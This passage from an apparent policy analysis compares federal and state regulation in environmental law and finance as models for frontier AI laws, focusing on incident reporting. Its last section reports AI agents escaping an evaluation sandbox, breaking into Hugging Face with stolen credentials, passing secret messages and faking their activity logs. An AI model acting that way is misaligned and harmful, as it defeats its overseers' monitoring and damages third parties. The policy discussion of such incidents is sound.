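The later study covers more than twice as many years, so it probably deserves more weight, but it examines only one of the three programmes in the earlier study and adds a new one. Both studies concern enforcement of rules that a federal agency had set. A federal standard stops states from competing by weakening the rule itself, but they can still compete by inspecting less.

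### California's car rules and the states that copy them

Cars are a better analogy for AI models than factories are, because manufacturers sell the same product nationwide. When Congress first regulated car emissions in 1965, it did not preempt the states, and several began work on their own rules. Congress preempted state standards for new vehicles in 1967, fearing what a federal court later called "an anarchic patchwork". It made an exception for any state that had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had.

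Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, California writes a standard and determines that its rules as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks EPA to waive preemption. EPA holds a hearing, takes comments and must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the act's requirements for federal standards, which include giving manufacturers enough time. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100 requests since 1967. EPA refused one, in 2008, and in 2019 withdrew one it had granted. With a waiver, California also takes on the other three tasks. Its waivers cover things like assembly-line tests, defect reports, recalls and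 certification fees.

Section 177, added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without EPA's permission. The adopted standards must be identical to California's, manufacturers must get at least two years' notice, and the state must have an EPA-approved air plan. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new light vehicles registered and 25.4 percent of new heavy vehicles.

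This limits how many versions of a rule can exist, not how many states may adopt one. A carmaker has at most two standards to meet, however many states follow California. New York and Illinois copied much of California's AI law voluntarily, and nothing obliges them to keep the copies identical, though a federal statute could.

It also let the country learn from what one state had tried. The federal government borrowed much of its first emission standards from California. In 1988 California required new cars to carry on-board systems that detect faults in pollution controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later.

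### How Congress revoked the waivers

The waiver depended on permission from a federal agency, although it looked secure for half a century. In February 2025, EPA relabelled three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new agency rule by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it.

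Congress cancelled all three waivers, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. One waiver had allowed California to require that all new passenger vehicles sold there be zero-emission by 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*. Another let it require a rising share of zero-emission trucks, and the third let it limit nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. Other states that had copied these standards lost their legal basis for them, since section 177 lets states copy only standards for which EPA has granted California a waiver.

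California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision about one state's request, not a rule of general application, and that both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had said so. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, an appeals court was still deciding in July 2026 which trade groups could join the case. Truck makers had also sued California's air regulator, and in October 2025 they won part of the preliminary injunction they wanted in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

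In June 2026 EPA relabelled four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July another two. California sued again, this time before Congress had voted, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the position before the June announcement. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), she noted that the waivers themselves state that they are not rules. She wrote that EPA was arguing both that it had reclassified them and that it had merely sent Congress a report. The administration appealed, and on 4 November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling as an intrusion on Congress's internal procedures (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The Senate had been expected to vote on some of the four in September but did not,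 and has effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure.

If Congress preempts state AI laws but lets some states keep theirs, the lesson is to put the exception in the statute. Congress could still repeal it, but only by passing another law. If an agency grants the exception instead, a later administration may be able to remove it more quickly.

### Accident reports and the toxic release inventory

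The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to report different information to different governments, depending on which can use it. Congress passed it in response to two leaks at Union Carbide plants. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. In both places, residents and emergency workers knew too little about what was inside the plant.

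If a plant releases a dangerous amount of a listed chemical, it must immediately notify the state emergency commission and the local planning committee in every area the release is likely to affect, then follow up in writing. Plants that store large quantities of hazardous chemicals also send a yearly inventory to the state commission, the local committee and the fire department, so that firefighters know what is in a burning warehouse before they enter it. This information goes to state and local bodies because local people have to act on it within minutes.

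The Toxics Release Inventory requires plants above certain thresholds to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into air, water and land. The reports go to EPA and the state, and EPA must publish them in a national database. Residents can use it to compare a factory with similar ones elsewhere, which helps because few could otherwise judge whether 40,000 pounds of a solvent is a lot. The federal act leaves most state and local law in place, so a state can require more. New Jersey passed its own right-to-know law in 1983 and still has it.

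There is some evidence that publication changes behaviour. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day EPA first released the figures, and that journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher pollution. A 2008 study by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead had a better comparison group. It covered 517 water systems in Massachusetts, where federal law had begun requiring larger utilities to mail customers a yearly report on contaminants. The requirement led those utilities to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

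Published figures depend on accurate reporting, however. EPA's own air monitors made it possible to check the inventory, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the monitor readings. Published data can also expose weak regulation. Sigman cites a 2003 study by Eric Helland and Andrew Whitford that used the inventory to show that toxic releases were higher in counties along state borders, where some of the pollution affects neighbouring states.

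Frontier AI laws already resemble this act in sending incident reports to state emergency offices and asking companies to publish frameworks. But the inventory lists pounds of a named chemical, so readers can rank two refineries. They can't rank two frontier AI frameworks the same way, because each is a company's own description of its methods. A common format would bring AI disclosure closer to the inventory, and a single national body should set it.

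### Chemicals that EPA is studying

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals in industrial and consumer products. EPA restricted very few under the original version, and in 1991 a court threw out most of its ban on asbestos. With so few federal restrictions, states passed bans of their own. In 2016 Congress rewrote the law in a compromise that required EPA to evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines and gave manufacturers more protection from state rules.

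How much a state may do now depends on how far EPA has got. Take a solvent used in paint stripper:

- Before EPA starts work on the solvent, a state may ban it.
- Once EPA has named it a high priority and published the scope of its evaluation, states may not adopt new restrictions on the uses and hazards within that scope. Existing restrictions remain in force. Lawyers call this "pause preemption".
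- The pause ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or misses the deadline, which is three years from the start of the evaluation plus a possible six months.
- If EPA concludes that the solvent poses no unreasonable risk, states can no longer restrict the uses it evaluated. If it finds such a risk, states may act again until EPA's own rule takes over.

Several kinds of state law survive even then. States keep restrictions they adopted before 22 April 2016, and measures taken under laws already in force in August 2003, such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer. They may make companies report information that federal law does not already require. They may adopt and enforce a rule identical to EPA's, with limits on penalising the same violation twice. They can also apply for a waiver. They may not order tests likely to produce information that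 EPA has already required.

This arrangement comes closer than the others to dividing power by task. It keeps states from duplicating EPA's tests but leaves room for state reporting rules and enforcement. It also ties preemption to what EPA has studied instead of to the whole subject of chemical safety. That is a narrower version of Bullock's proposal that Congress displace only as much state law as it replaces.

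The pause is harder to defend because it stops states from acting when EPA has promised an answer but not given one. The deadline limits the damage, and it is a better safeguard than a fixed expiry date because states regain their power if the agency misses it. For AI, though, a three-year evaluation would be too slow. A developer may replace its best model several times in that period, so states would still be waiting for findings on a model that few people use any more.

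### Pollution has a place

All four arrangements rely on geography in ways that do not work for frontier AI. A carmaker can sell one version of a car in California and another in Nevada, but a developer offers the same model in both. A waiver would therefore suit only AI duties that leave the model unchanged, such as reports and audits.

The duty to notify every area likely to be affected also applies differently to AI. A leak at a chemical plant might affect two counties, but a theft of model weights is likely to affect the whole country, and no local fire department can do anything about it. Either all fifty states receive the same sensitive report, or one office receives it and decides whom to tell.

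Checking is also harder for frontier AI. An Ohio inspector can sample a chimney's emissions without the company's help, but the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's computers and in the knowledge of its staff. Sigman could detect lax states because federal scientists measured rivers on both sides of state borders. Nobody measures catastrophic risk state by state, so a federal agency supervising state AI regulators would have to judge them by measures such as how many reports they read and how quickly they followed up.

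Greenhouse gases are the closest environmental parallel to catastrophic AI risk, and the area where California's waiver has been most contested. EPA has refused a waiver only once, in 2008, for the state's first greenhouse gas standards for cars. It reasoned that because climate change is a global problem, California could not show the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" the law requires. It reversed that decision the following year. If Congress put the same test in an AI statute, California would face this objection again, because its residents are in no more danger from a frontier model than anyone else. Its better argument would be that most of the developers are in the state, along with the employees who know what the models can do.

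## How financial regulation divides the work

A bank can choose its main regulator, unlike a factory in Ohio, which cannot choose whether the state or EPA sets its pollution limits. A bank needs a charter, the licence to exist and operate as a bank, and can apply to either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. A bank with an OCC charter is called a national bank. According to *Money and Federalism* (2025), the United States is the only country where both levels of government charter, regulate and supervise banks. The table shows who mainly performs each task in banking and in three other parts of finance.

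| | Sets the rule | Receives information | Checks it | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National banks | Congress and federal agencies; states where their law survives | OCC | OCC | OCC; state attorneys general can sue |
| State-chartered banks | State and federal agencies | State and federal agencies | State and federal examiners, often in turn | State and federal agencies |
| Shares listed on national exchanges | Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | SEC | SEC | SEC; states can prosecute fraud |
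| Cybersecurity at firms licensed in New York | New York's financial regulator | The same | The same | The same |
| Stablecoin issuers up to $10 billion | States, if a federal committee approves their rules | States | States | States; federal agencies in emergencies |

### Displacing state lending laws in 2004

States charter and supervise 79 percent of US banks, according to *Building a Durable Bank Supervisory Framework*, a paper from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' professional association. National banks are fewer but include most of the largest banks. They must obey much state law, such as contract and property law, but the states and the federal government have long argued over how much other state law applies to them.

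In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgages, which have abusive terms such as very high fees or heavy penalties for paying off early. Other states followed. In January 2004 the OCC issued two rules in response to such laws. One freed national banks from most state limits on mortgage lending. The other barred states from inspecting national banks or taking enforcement action against them, even over state laws that still applied. When the OCC (2004) issued the second rule, it acknowledged objections that the rule contradicted the basic idea of a dual system. *National Bank Act Preemption* (2004) defended both rules and credited them with ending confusion about which state laws bound national banks.

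The change directly affected only national banks in states with predatory-lending laws, so economists could estimate its effects by comparing counties. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, uses national banks' share of mortgages in each county before the change, in states with and without such laws. Comparing the tenth of counties where that share was highest with the tenth where it was lowest, the paper estimates that the OCC's action raised annual lending by about 11 percent between 2004 and 2006. House prices and local employment rose with lending, then fell sharply. Fewer borrowers fell behind on their payments during the boom, but more did in the bust.

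In a second study, with Sanket Korgaonkar, they found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties once state law no longer stopped them. Competitors still bound by state law responded by selling more of the complicated mortgages those laws did not restrict, such as interest-only loans.

These studies don't show that preemption caused the financial crisis. Many of the riskiest loans came from lenders without a national charter, and some of the extra borrowers presumably welcomed the loans. But the episode is a fair test of Bullock's matching rule for preemption. The OCC replaced the state laws with its own rule, which banned loans based on the home's value without regard to whether the borrower could repay. That rule was much less extensive than the detailed state limits it displaced.

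### Inspecting a company and suing it

The OCC bases its claim to be the only inspector of national banks on the National Bank Act of 1864, which reserves "visitorial powers" to the federal government. This is an old legal term for a ruler's right to look into a corporation's affairs. Two Supreme Court cases settled what the term covers.

Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina company that lent in Michigan, was registered with Michigan's financial regulator from 1997 to 2003. It paid an annual fee and let state examiners inspect its books. Then it became a subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank, and told Michigan it was giving up its registration. The Supreme Court sided with the company, 5–3, in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank, N. A.* (2007). The majority reasoned that Congress had protected national banks from duplicate inspections, and that this protection should not depend on whether a bank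 lends through a department or a subsidiary.

The other case began in 2005, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for unpublished information about their lending to check whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him. The OCC conceded that some state laws bound national banks, but it forbade states to enforce them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, with a judge controlling which documents the state can demand. But the state may not inspect the bank's records on demand or subpoena them on its own authority.

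Congress could divide the work the same way for frontier AI. A single federal body would examine developers' models and internal records, and state attorneys general, who already sue AI developers under general laws, would keep the power to take them to court. Developers would face one set of inspectors, and states could sue even if the federal body did not act.

The main difficulty for a state that can sue but not inspect is getting evidence. An attorney general needs some reason to suspect a breach before suing, and Spitzer had one because federal law requires mortgage lenders to publish data on their loans. A state that cannot inspect an AI developer would have to rely on what the company publishes, copies of incident reports, or tips from the company's employees. Federal financial regulators can pay awards for such tips. If Congress let states sue but cut off all of these sources, it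 could not expect the power to sue to be of much use.

### How much interference is too much

After the financial crisis, Congress returned some authority to the states. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the OCC set aside a state consumer finance law only if the law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes" with their powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. When the OCC finds interference, the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified* requires it to decide case by case, support its finding with substantial evidence, and review each decision at least every five years. The act also put subsidiaries such as Wachovia Mortgage back under state law, undoing that part of *Watters*, and wrote the *Cuomo* rule into the statute.

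The words "significantly interferes" have proved hard to apply. Mortgage lenders often collect property taxes and insurance premiums from borrowers each month and hold the money in an escrow account until the bills fall due. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on that money. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), borrowers argued before the Supreme Court that this requirement applied to national banks too. The justices unanimously declined to set a clear rule and told the lower court to weigh the nature and degree of the interference by comparing New York's law with those in earlier cases. In those cases, one state could not stop national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, but another could make them hand over abandoned deposits.

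Judges have since made the comparison and disagreed. On 5 May 2026 the appeals court in New York held, by two votes to one, that federal law preempts the interest requirement, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Second Circuit Holds State Mortgage-Escrow Interest Laws Are Preempted by Federal Law* (2026). Appeals courts in Boston and San Francisco had ruled the other way on similar laws. Ten days after the New York ruling, the OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) declared New York's law and its equivalents in 13 other states and territories preempted. The agency maintained that it did not have to show that the laws cost banks money, because that would vary with each bank's size and the state of the economy. Critics accuse it of reviving the approach Congress curtailed after the crisis, according to Sanneh's *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (2026). Finkelstein's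 *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption* (2026) reports that ten states sued the agency in August. In October the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration for its views on whether to take up the question again, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*.

Sixteen years after Dodd-Frank, a national bank still cannot be sure whether it owes a New York customer 2 percent interest. If Congress preempted state AI laws that "significantly interfere" with developing frontier models, companies and states could spend as long finding out whether a 72-hour reporting deadline counts as significant interference. It would be better for the statute to list the state duties that survive.

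### Two examiners for the same bank

Most state-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures their deposits. Under the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules, state and federal examiners take turns, with 12 or 18 months between examinations. Each examination produces a rating called CAMELS, after the initials of its six parts, which include capital, management and liquidity. Scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

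Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two kinds of examiner. Because examiners alternate on a set schedule, neither kind should systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did for the same banks, and state examiners raised ratings more often, which partly offset the downgrades. The gap was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion.

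Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits under federal examiners than under state ones, probably because federal examiners made them admit and deal with problems. States with a larger gap between their own ratings and the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had more trouble repaying the government money they received during the crisis. Local unemployment was the best predictor of state leniency. Shortages of money and staff also mattered, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

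In a rebuttal of an earlier draft, CSBS (2012) objected that state and federal examiners usually confer before settling a rating, so nobody can attribute a rating to one side alone. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating is the correct one, since state examiners know local conditions and can often fix a problem without a downgrade. Finally, it pointed out that the banks that destabilised the financial system were large institutions under federal supervision, and that federal regulators had never classed the biggest recipients of taxpayer aid as problem banks.

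The first objection probably strengthens the study's finding, because examiners who confer should give more similar ratings, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true one. The second objection is stronger. The link between leniency and failure is some evidence that the tougher ratings were right, but high unemployment makes examiners more lenient and also makes banks fail, so it may explain part of the link. On the last objection, federal examiners may be strict with small state banks while other federal officials are lax with very large banks, and the OCC's conduct in 2004 supports this possibility.

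The unemployment result is the most worrying one for frontier AI. A California official who must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough will know how many Californians work there, and local loyalty could influence the decision. That loyalty would have less influence on duties that require little judgement, such as filing a report within 15 days. The study therefore supports giving states the tasks with clear answers and having a national body judge safeguards, provided that body has no stake of its own in the companies.

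Rotating state and federal bank examiners also affects how well one regulator backs up the other. Before the rotation, both examined banks in the same period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once they alternated. Alternating saves banks some paperwork, but each bank loses its stricter examiner half the time.

### Who may approve a share and who may punish a lie

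States regulated the sale of shares before the federal government did. Under their "blue sky" laws, which began in Kansas in 1911, a company had to register an offering in each state where it wanted to sell. Many states also had merit review, which let officials refuse an offering as unfair to investors even if the company had disclosed everything. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because regulators thought them too risky.

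In the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, Congress ended state registration and merit review for most large offerings, including shares listed on national exchanges. The SEC registers these offerings and reviews what companies disclose, but does not judge whether a share is a good buy. States kept the power to investigate and punish fraud.

They have used that power. New York had no say over which shares go on sale, but in 2002 Spitzer used a 1921 state fraud statute to investigate a problem that the SEC had missed. He published emails in which analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to customers. Other regulators, including the SEC, joined the inquiry, and in 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in total.

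A similar split would suit frontier AI better than a split by subject. Deciding whether a model may be sold resembles merit review, because one state's refusal can affect everyone. New York has already dropped its deployment ban. Lying in a published framework resembles fraud. The offence is the same in every state, so extra enforcers add little to the cost of complying. But while a misled investor can show a loss, a false statement about safeguards may harm nobody until there is a disaster, so a state AI law has to punish the statement itself.

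### A state rule that spread

New York's Department of Financial Services has shown that a state can impose detailed requirements on financial companies without help from Congress. Its cybersecurity rule, which took effect on 1 March 2017, requires companies licensed by the department to run a security programme, put a named person in charge of it, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and have someone senior certify compliance every year.

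The rule covers state-chartered banks, insurers and mortgage companies, wherever they are headquartered. It does not cover national banks unless they hold another licence from the department. An insurer based in Ohio can in principle protect only its New York business, but customer data usually sits on shared systems, so it is easier to secure all of them.

Other regulators then copied the rule. Later in 2017 the association of state insurance commissioners published a similar model law, which many states have adopted. When the Federal Trade Commission rewrote its data security rule for non-bank lenders in 2021, it drew mainly on New York's rule and that model law. This is what Brandeis hoped for from state experiments, although New York's rule already applied to many companies in other states.

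The office that will enforce New York's frontier AI law is in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's 2017 cybersecurity rule. Both the law and the rule set a 72-hour reporting deadline. But when the department wrote the cybersecurity rule, it had examined banks and insurers for years and could withdraw their licences. It has no such history with AI developers, so its first AI rules are less likely to be good enough for others to copy.

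### State supervision up to a size limit

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. To support that value, its issuer keeps a dollar of safe assets in reserve for each token. If holders doubt the reserves, they may all try to cash in at once, as in a bank run. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets national requirements for reserves and disclosure and divides supervision by issuer size.

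An issuer with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding may choose a state regulator, as long as the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC decides whether a state's rules qualify. An issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to move to federal supervision, unless it gets a waiver or stops issuing new coins until it is back under the limit. Federal agencies can act against a smaller issuer in an emergency after notifying its state regulator. The OCC finalised its own rules for issuers in October 2026. These are expected to set the baseline for state regimes, according to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*.

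The GENIUS Act's size threshold would itself do little for AI. It makes sense for stablecoins because a small issuer's collapse would hurt fewer people, and there may be many small issuers. State frontier AI laws, however, place their heaviest duties on the largest companies. A similar threshold for AI would put nearly all of those companies under federal regulation and leave the states with developers they have mostly chosen not to regulate.

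The approval procedure is more useful. It would work like SB 53's provision for accepting a federal reporting rule, but with the federal government accepting state rules. Congress could set a national rule for incident reports and let any state with a matching rule receive them. The danger is that officials who approve a state's rules can also turn against them, as California found with its car waivers. A statute could reduce this risk by stating what a state rule must contain and letting a court review a refusal.

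### Charters for AI companies

Hodges and Cochrane (2025), in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, propose applying the bank model to AI. Both work at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wrote after the Senate voted down a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which they opposed. Congress would authorise the federal government and the states to issue "AI charters" to companies that develop or deploy frontier AI for consumers. The charters would be optional, and companies without one would continue to comply with each state's laws. Companies with a charter would get some protection from lawsuits in return for meeting the issuer's criteria on matters such as transparency, child safety and data handling.

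Under one proposal for AI charters, if Elon Musk's company xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. Governments would compete to offer attractive charters, as states do with corporate law, and federal minimum protections would prevent a race to the bottom. Verret (2021) similarly proposed competing state charters for financial technology companies, modelled on incorporation, as an alternative to a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

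The proposal would spare companies the cost of complying with several sets of rules while letting states keep trying different ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) likewise treats banks' choice between state and federal charters as a strength of American banking. Critics object that companies will pick the least demanding regulator, a practice they call charter shopping.

Banks take regulators into account. Agarwal and colleagues found that a state's leniency relative to federal examiners was related to banks' decisions to enter it or relocate there. During the years they studied, JPMorgan Chase moved its lead bank from a national to a state charter and back, although mergers and changes in the law also prompt such moves. Cryptocurrency companies are now seeking national trust charters. The OCC has approved at least nine for firms they control, with more than a dozen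 applications pending, according to *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026), which attributes the appeal to having a single regulator and freedom from many state laws. Neither advantage is the same as lax supervision, so the demand for these charters is evidence that companies shop for charters, but only weak evidence that they shop for lenient supervision.

The clearest warning is the 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that chartered savings banks and relied on the fees they paid. Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of the agency's income. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delayed action by the bank's regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide had switched to the same agency from the Office of the Comptroller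 of the Currency in 2007. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also restricted banks from changing charters while under a serious enforcement order.

A state that chartered frontier developers would be in a weaker position than that agency. There are only a handful of such companies, so the state could lose most of its fees, along with the prestige and perhaps some jobs, if one left. Most of the people put at risk by lenient oversight would live outside the state. The comparison with corporate law does not help much either, because Delaware's rules mainly govern disputes between a company's directors and shareholders, and investors who dislike those rules can refuse to buy the shares. People harmed by a pathogen that a model helped to make would not have agreed to the chartering state's rules.

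Hodges and Cochrane recommend a federal minimum, but the bank evidence shows that a minimum on paper is not enough. State and federal examiners applied the same rating system to the same banks and still reached different results. Federal examiners protect depositors by also visiting state-chartered banks, on behalf of agencies that no state can replace. Under an equivalent system for AI, a national body would check every frontier developer's safeguards, whichever government chartered the developer. No single company could threaten the body's funding by leaving, and developers under investigation would have to stay with their current regulator.

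With those conditions, companies would have little left to choose in catastrophic-risk regulation. Charters would work better for the consumer questions Hodges and Cochrane list, such as how a chatbot should treat children. A bad rule on those questions still harms people in other states, but regulators can see the results and correct the rule.

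## Reporting safety incidents

Of the four frontier AI duties, incident reporting most resembles the chemical-accident and banking rules. The company tells a public office when something goes wrong, and the office decides whether to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company, Hugging Face. California's emergency office concluded that the state's reporting law did not cover the incident.

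### What a developer must report, and to whom

Under California law, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers file through a confidential online portal that the public can also use. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

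New York requires the same four things, but within 72 hours, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The Illinois General Assembly also allows 72 hours and requires the developer to notify both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. In California and Illinois, developers must also notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

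The nearest federal counterpart is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. The table compares that text with the state laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
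| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general may opt in |
| Theft of model weights | Only if someone dies or is injured | Same as California | Same as California | Always |
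| Loss of control of a model | Only if someone dies or is injured | Same as California | Same as California | Always |
| Model deceives its developer | If this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

All four cover every frontier developer, including companies below the revenue threshold that triggers the heavier duties.

Few people see a report once a company has filed it. California and Illinois both exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office or Attorney General may share a report with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but neither has to. The Illinois rule is nearly the same. Officials in both states must, however, review every report a developer files.

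The public instead gets a yearly summary, with the details anonymised and combined. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far. The state does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. The Illinois summary is due in January 2029, two years after the law takes effect, while the House bill would require one by January 2028. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a summary that hides which company had the incident may be too vague for the others to learn from.

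### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Under the state definition, a developer that finds thieves have copied its best model does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt, by which time the police and hospitals may already know. The House bill would require a report within three days, while officials could still warn likely targets.

A wider definition can cover trivial events. Unauthorised access to weights could include an engineer opening a file without clearance. Neither the Illinois act nor the House bill defines loss of control, so a developer might have to decide whether an agent that ignored one instruction counts. If the penalties are high, companies will report trivial events to be safe, and the serious reports will be harder to spot.

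Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the threshold for reporting is too high when a report requires only a date and a short statement. They would reserve narrow categories for more demanding duties. They want companies to report theft and loss of control even without harm, along with events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safeguards. A regulator could then adjust the list as it learned which events matter.

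Under the wider test, a company would have to guess what a regulator would find unexpected. A list of specific events, such as any theft of model weights or any model reaching the internet without permission, would be easier to follow, and the regulator could add to it. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has the problem under control.

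Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate, wider federal bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, in the U.S. House in June 2026. Reports under this bill would also go to the Commerce Department. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

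To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. According to the company's technical report, agents began using that service to communicate with one another, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI does not indicate that anyone told them to.

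The agents worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and they used stolen credentials to get into its systems. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

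Three of the four categories in the state definition clearly don't fit. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage came nowhere near a billion dollars. That leaves deception, which has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found they had. According to Mission Local, agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.
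- It must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the test was designed to measure hacking inside the sandbox and not to provoke deception.
- It must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since the attack did little damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

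A regulator could reasonably argue either way about whether the incident met the third condition. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The incident fell short of the definition only in scale, and the condition concerns risk rather than harm already done.

California's regulator read SB 53 narrowly. At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, about two weeks before the METR findings came out, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The hearing's background paper had described the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than a billion dollars of damage. It left out deception,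 the one category that might have applied.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they would probably have made no difference. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the incident would not have triggered a report in any of the three states. The July House bill probably would have covered it, because the bill does not require an injury, and agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company are out of their developer's control on any ordinary reading.

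#### When the clock would have started

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident. The 72-hour deadlines in Illinois and in the House bill run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three deadlines therefore depend on what OpenAI knew and when, not on when the escape happened.

In a multistate letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited a Reuters report that the company did not notice the escape for a week. If OpenAI knew by 15 July, a week after the escape, a 72-hour report would have been due on 18 July and a California report on 30 July. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, which would have been three days after the first deadline and nine days before the second.

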